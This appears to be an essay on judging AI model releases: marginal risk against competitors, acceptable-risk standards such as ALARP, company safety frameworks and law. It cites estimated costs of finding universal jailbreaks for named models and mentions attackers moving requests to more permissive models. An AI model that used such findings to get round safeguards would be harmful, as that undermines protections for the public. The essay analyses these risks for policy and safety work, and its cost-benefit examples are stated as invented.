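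OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements for an area of High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that level of capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

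Having stronger safeguards than a careless competitor may not mean much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one in every field tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one by its method at more than $14,000. A developer could make its safeguards many times weaker than Fable's and still have stronger ones than Grok's. The requirement not to increase overall risk is therefore the more important part of OpenAI's clause.

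### Small additions and a rising baseline

A limit on each model's marginal risk does not limit the total risk. Suppose each model may add up to $2.5 million of expected damage a year, the limit used in the earlier example. If twenty models each add $2 million, all of them pass, and together they add $40 million a year.

The problem is worse when the models are substitutes. Suppose five companies sell the same dangerous ability, which leads to $50 million of damage a year. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use the other four. Each company can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is about zero, but if all five withdrew, the damage would stop. Each company's calculation is correct but covers only what it can change by acting alone, and only an agreement or a law can limit what the companies do together.

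The same thing can happen over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new model raises expected harm by 5% over the models already on sale, no single release looks alarming, but fourteen releases almost double the harm. A developer can prevent this by keeping the baseline fixed, as OpenAI does when it compares the biological help its models give with the tools available in 2021. In its policy, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is limited.

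Measuring risk against a moving baseline is sometimes right. Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe. Today the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Here defenders caught up as well as attackers. The capability gain also falls when a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, but defenders may be no better prepared. A developer that cites a low marginal risk should therefore explain whether defenders have caught up too.

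### Available does not mean easy to use

Even if a weaker model can already produce the right answer, its mistakes hinder a novice more than an expert. A new model that gives the right answer at once therefore adds little for the expert but a lot for the novice. A developer has to compare how much each model helps the kinds of people it is worried about, not just show that the weaker model can produce the answer at least once.

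Switching to another model also takes effort, and some attackers will give up or attract attention while trying. How many depends on who they are. The platform behind the chikungunya project moved its sensitive requests to more permissive models within days, so *r* may be close to 1 for organised groups. FAR.AI's results suggest that switching could be easy even for people with little skill, since some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. But FAR.AI's prices for jailbreaks measure only how hard the safeguards are to break, and a model that costs $58 to jailbreak is a poor substitute for Mythos if it is much worse at writing exploits.

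### Who makes the comparison

The developer usually chooses the substitutes, the tasks and the baseline date, and it profits if the marginal risk looks small. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers also grade reported jailbreaks themselves and have a reason to understate their severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Governments have interests too. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and a Commerce official later testified that no other agencies had formally reviewed the June order, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

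Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard and tell every affected developer about them. It could also give the same tasks, including some the developer had not chosen, to the jailbroken model, the unguarded model and the best substitutes. In June 2026, that comparison could have shown within days whether the Fable bypass gave attackers anything they could not already get.

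## Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable

A fair comparison with competing models would show a developer how much risk a release adds. To decide whether that risk is acceptable, the developer also needs a standard. Safety engineers, regulators and AI companies use three main standards, and the same model can meet one and fail another.

### Three standards

Under a fixed limit, the developer chooses a severity *S* and a probability *L* in advance, and releases the model only if

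P(harm of severity *S* or worse within a year) < *L*

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues used a limit of this kind, a 0.1% ceiling, to explain safety cases. Their ceiling applies to a set period of use instead of a year, and it stays the same however useful the model is.

British safety law instead requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, often shortened to ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, set out three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), based on one person's chance of being killed in a year:

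| Band | Chance of death per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually just maintain the existing precautions |

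The HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It considers the risk intolerable if the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 per year.

In the tolerable band, the operator has to adopt each further safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. If a measure costs *C* and prevents expected harm worth *H*, the operator may reject it only when

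*C* > *k* × *H*

where *k* is greater than 1. The HSE has no fixed value for *k*. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was. In a prosecution, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The benefit standard permits a release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. When several versions are possible, the developer should choose the one whose benefits exceed its harm by the most. Under this standard, a large enough benefit can justify any level of risk.

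### One release, three answers

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The worst realistic misuse is an attack on a power grid that kills 60 people and does $100 billion of damage, counting the deaths. The company could release the model as it is, or first add a close review of customers that halves the risk but costs $20 million a year in staff and lost business. All the numbers are invented:

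| Option | Chance of the attack per year | Expected damage per year | Benefit per year | Benefit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $200 million | $190 million |
| Release with the review | 1 in 20,000 | $5 million | $180 million | $175 million |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company has set a fixed limit of 1 in 50,000 for attacks that kill more than 50 people, it can't release either version. Under the benefit standard, it should release the model as it is, because the review costs more than the damage it prevents.

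The attack's probability is below the HSE's limit for disasters, so under ALARP the company may go ahead but has to consider the review. The review costs four times as much as the damage it prevents. That is not grossly disproportionate if *k* is 10, so the company must add the review, but it could leave the review out if *k* is 2.

The HSE's bands for individual risk would not have helped much. If the grid serves 10 million people, each person's chance of dying in the attack is less than one in a billion per year, far inside the broadly acceptable band. Those bands suit a chemical plant with a few hundred neighbours. Misuse of AI can spread a large risk across so many people that it looks negligible for each of them, so a developer using the HSE's criteria should choose the one for disasters.

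All three answers also depend on the estimate of 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's estimates for new weapons covered a 400-fold range. With the same spread around the $10 million here, the expected damage could be from $500,000 to $200 million, and the top of that range would cancel the whole benefit.

### The standards companies use

Anthropic uses the benefit standard. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes how it aims to ensure, from the point of view of the world at large, "that the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Each risk report must explain whether, and why, Anthropic believes the benefits justify the identified risks. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026.

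The policy's industry-wide recommendations are closer to a fixed limit, because they rule out a significant rise in the chance of catastrophe regardless of the model's benefits. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation on known chemical and biological weapons, but does not guarantee that it will.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company began rewriting this August, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability. "Minimize" suggests ALARP, but the framework has no test for when a further safeguard would cost too much. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A fixed limit on risk would also need a maximum probability for such harm, which OpenAI has not set. The invented attack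 on the power grid would fall below both severity thresholds.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case once a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, and a governance body inside the company must judge the case adequate. When Google DeepMind announced the September 2025 version, it described the purpose as showing that risks "have been reduced to manageable levels", a phrase compatible with all three standards.

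None of these texts gives a maximum probability. The companies have a reasonable excuse, because a precise limit is not much use when the estimates are so uncertain. But without a limit, an outsider who accepts a company's estimate of the risk still can't show that the company has broken its own rule.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a fixed limit, although it never gave a number. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if the measures were not ready. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0 in February 2026, citing the collective action problem described earlier.

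Williams and Freund list several requirements that Anthropic dropped along with it. Anthropic had committed to protecting its models' weights against theft by states once the models became capable enough, and now only recommends this for the industry. It had also promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It kept all its existing protections.

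The strongest argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a risk is high without having to stop, which should make the admission easier.

But Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies going ahead. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first, and Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will now weaken their promises without copying the new reports.

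Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both can be right. Anthropic did give that warning, but it is hard for other people to plan around a promise that a company can revise when keeping it becomes difficult.

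In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even when it has not promised to delay. That leaves the decision to the company's judgement of the benefits and drawbacks at the time.

### Are the benefits real and large?

The benefit argument for a release has four premises:

1. The benefits are real and large.
2. They depend on this release, and a more restricted one would not provide them.
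3. The people exposed to the risk share in the benefits.
4. The company can judge its own case fairly.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives evidence for the first. It describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to produce situation reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an International Rescue Committee team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

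These results are useful, but most are intermediate. A faster report helps patients only if someone acts on it sooner, and the examples don't show how many people recovered who would otherwise have died. They also don't show how much of the work another company's model could have done. A developer that subtracts the harm attackers could do with competing models should also subtract the good that customers could do with them.

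In its risk reports, Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds beyond the rest of the industry. In the benefits section of the February report, it argues that staying at the frontier lets it put extra effort into especially beneficial uses such as the life sciences, make safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy, and inform governments and the public more credibly. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for non-profits and tools for searching scientific literature that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks.

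This is a more honest way to count, but it makes the benefits harder to measure because they now consist largely of influence over other companies and governments. The report does not estimate their total value. Anthropic also acknowledges a possible harm that it can't estimate: its success may speed up AI development everywhere. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic is unsure whether the overall effect is good or bad.

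In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". This was easier to accept because the company rated all the main risks as low or very low, so the benefits did not have to be large to outweigh them. It expected the benefits section to become more important if the risks rose. The argument would then depend mainly on the benefits, which are measured less than any other part of it.

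### Do the benefits need this release?

Comparing a release only with no release can make an unnecessary risk look justified. Suppose a biology model would bring $150 million of benefit and $5 million of expected harm a year if only vetted laboratories could use it, and $200 million of benefit and $80 million of expected harm if anyone could. General release would be better than no release, but compared with restricted access it adds only $50 million of benefit and $75 million of expected harm, so the company should keep the model restricted.

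Dario Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about AI as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and what safeguards they use, whereas people used to ask him whether the benefits were worth the risks as if the risks were fixed. By the same reasoning, a company can't justify a release just by showing that the model does more good than harm. It also has to show that stronger safeguards would reduce the benefits by more than they reduced the harm.

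Many of the benefits cited in Anthropic's risk reports come from being a leading company, so they can't justify a particular release. Anthropic can evidently stay at the frontier without selling every model it builds. According to Mowshowitz, the August risk report describes "Model 2", an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic intends to use only internally.

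Restrictions also have downsides. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to every use that might help someone develop a new biological weapon, because doing so could slow beneficial life sciences research. It was unsure whether any way of making this risk very low would do society more good than harm. It then blocked most biology on the more capable Fable 5 until it had a better classifier. This is how the benefit standard should work, with the answer changing as the risk and the downsides of reducing it change. But Anthropic did not publish the estimates of harm and benefit that would let others check whether each decision was right.

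### Who benefits and who is at risk?

The benefit standard adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. It counts a hospital patient's death in a power failure as a loss and a software company's savings on programming as a gain, even if the two are unconnected. The total can be positive while some people bear a risk they never agreed to and get nothing in return.

The usual defence of exposing people who don't use AI models to their risks is that these people benefit too. People who have never used Claude are safer when someone uses it to fix a flaw in their phone, and anyone may one day need a drug that AI helped to design. Societies also accept many risks to bystanders, such as those from lorries and chemical plants. This defence works fairly well for software security, where patches often protect the same people whom attacks put at risk. It is weaker for pandemics, which would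 reach countries where AI companies don't offer their most capable models.

The HSE's bands partly reflect this difference. Workers, who have a job and some say in how it is done, may face ten times as much risk as members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. A developer could similarly count harm to bystanders more heavily than benefits to customers. If it multiplied that harm by 20, general release of the power grid model would only break even, because the $10 million of expected damage would count as $200 million, the same as the benefit.

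When an activity puts bystanders at risk, a government they can vote out has usually approved it or set rules for it. AI companies have made many of these decisions themselves, and few people seem to want that. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

### Can a company judge its own case?

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Both work for a company that earns money from releases. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic could hardly be expected to conclude that its own work fails the test, and Williams and Freund say the company is grading its own homework.

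The problem is worse when the evidence is opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one of Anthropic's ratings in February rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because the company's models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The staff knew the models well and may have been right, but an outsider can't repeat the measurement.

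Anthropic has some internal checks. At least 200 employees can read the full report, and staff can anonymously report policy breaches, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. In August, the company also published embarrassing failures that it could have kept private. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to act sensibly when a danger is obvious, even if no threshold technically applies, but also to rewrite a threshold that blocks a seemingly harmless release.

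A company knows more than anyone else about its models, so it should estimate their risks and benefits, but it is badly placed to decide how much risk other people should accept. Anthropic largely accepts this in its policy, where it suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. Until a third party has that authority, the premise about acceptable risk is the weakest of the four.

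### The rabies vaccine comparison

American product liability law has a category for products that are useful but can't be made safe. The American Law Institute described it in 1965, in a comment to section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which quite often caused serious injury, but selling it was justified because untreated rabies leads to a dreadful death. If the manufacturer prepared such a product properly and gave proper directions and warnings, the product would not count as defective, and the manufacturer would not be strictly liable (liable even without carelessness) for the injuries it caused.

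An AI developer could similarly argue that nobody knows how to build a model that finds flaws for defenders but not for attackers, that the benefits are large, and that it publishes the risks. The comparison is helpful in one respect, because the defence puts a burden on the seller by covering only products that can't be made safe "in the present state of human knowledge". If a classifier or limiting access to vetted users would remove much of the danger and keep most of the benefit, the developer can't call that danger unavoidable.

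The comparison with the vaccine fails for the victims of misuse, because a warning can justify a risk to the person who accepts it but can't replace anyone else's consent. A patient bitten by a rabid dog takes both the risk and the benefit of the vaccine, and can weigh a warning about side effects. If a criminal uses the model to lock a hospital's computers, the criminal has seen the warning, but the people in the hospital are the ones who need protecting. They didn't choose to use the model, never saw the warning, and couldn't have acted on it if they had.

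Another difference is that the vaccine causes harm in ordinary use, while the model causes this kind of harm when someone misuses it. A court would have to consider whether the developer should have foreseen the crime and done more to prevent it. A developer that has published a detailed risk report about that crime could hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

The later history of vaccines offers a better model. In 1986 Congress limited lawsuits against the makers of childhood vaccines and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by the vaccines. Under a similar scheme for AI, the customers who benefit would pay part of the victims' losses, though an attack would be no less likely. The scheme would do little after a pandemic, when the damage could exceed anything a fund or a company could pay.

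### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to a legal rule on acceptable risk. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Under its safety and security chapter, a company has to:

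1. define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what the model can do, or other suitable criteria if tiers don't fit;
2. justify how it will use them to decide whether each risk is acceptable, leaving room for errors in the assessment;
3. go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and otherwise restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it at all;
4. explain the decision to the EU's AI Office, including the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

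The Code requires signatories to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable but lets them choose the standard. It also covers more risks than some companies' own policies. Signatories have to consider cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control, whereas Anthropic's risk reports don't treat cyberattacks as a main threat. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.

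California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about openness. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and review their safeguards before deployment. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The attack on the power grid would easily qualify. But the law does not set a probability above which a developer must hold a model back.

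New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts are used to deciding what is unreasonable, so the ban could have become a real standard for acceptable risk. The governor signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

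### Who can overrule the company

Within the companies, few people can overrule a decision to release. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the risk report after the chief executive has approved it. They must give their own approval only when the company relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate accepts the remaining risk for the company, and the board can reverse the decision.

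Outside the company, the European Commission has the clearest power to act. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what a company with billions in revenue could earn from a risky release.

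The US government showed in June that it could use export controls to take a model off the market. Congress designed those controls for other purposes, and they include no test of whether a model's benefits justify its risk. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, proposed requiring developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and answer to the government. If Congress adopted this proposal, it would still have to choose among the three standards or leave the choice to a regulator.
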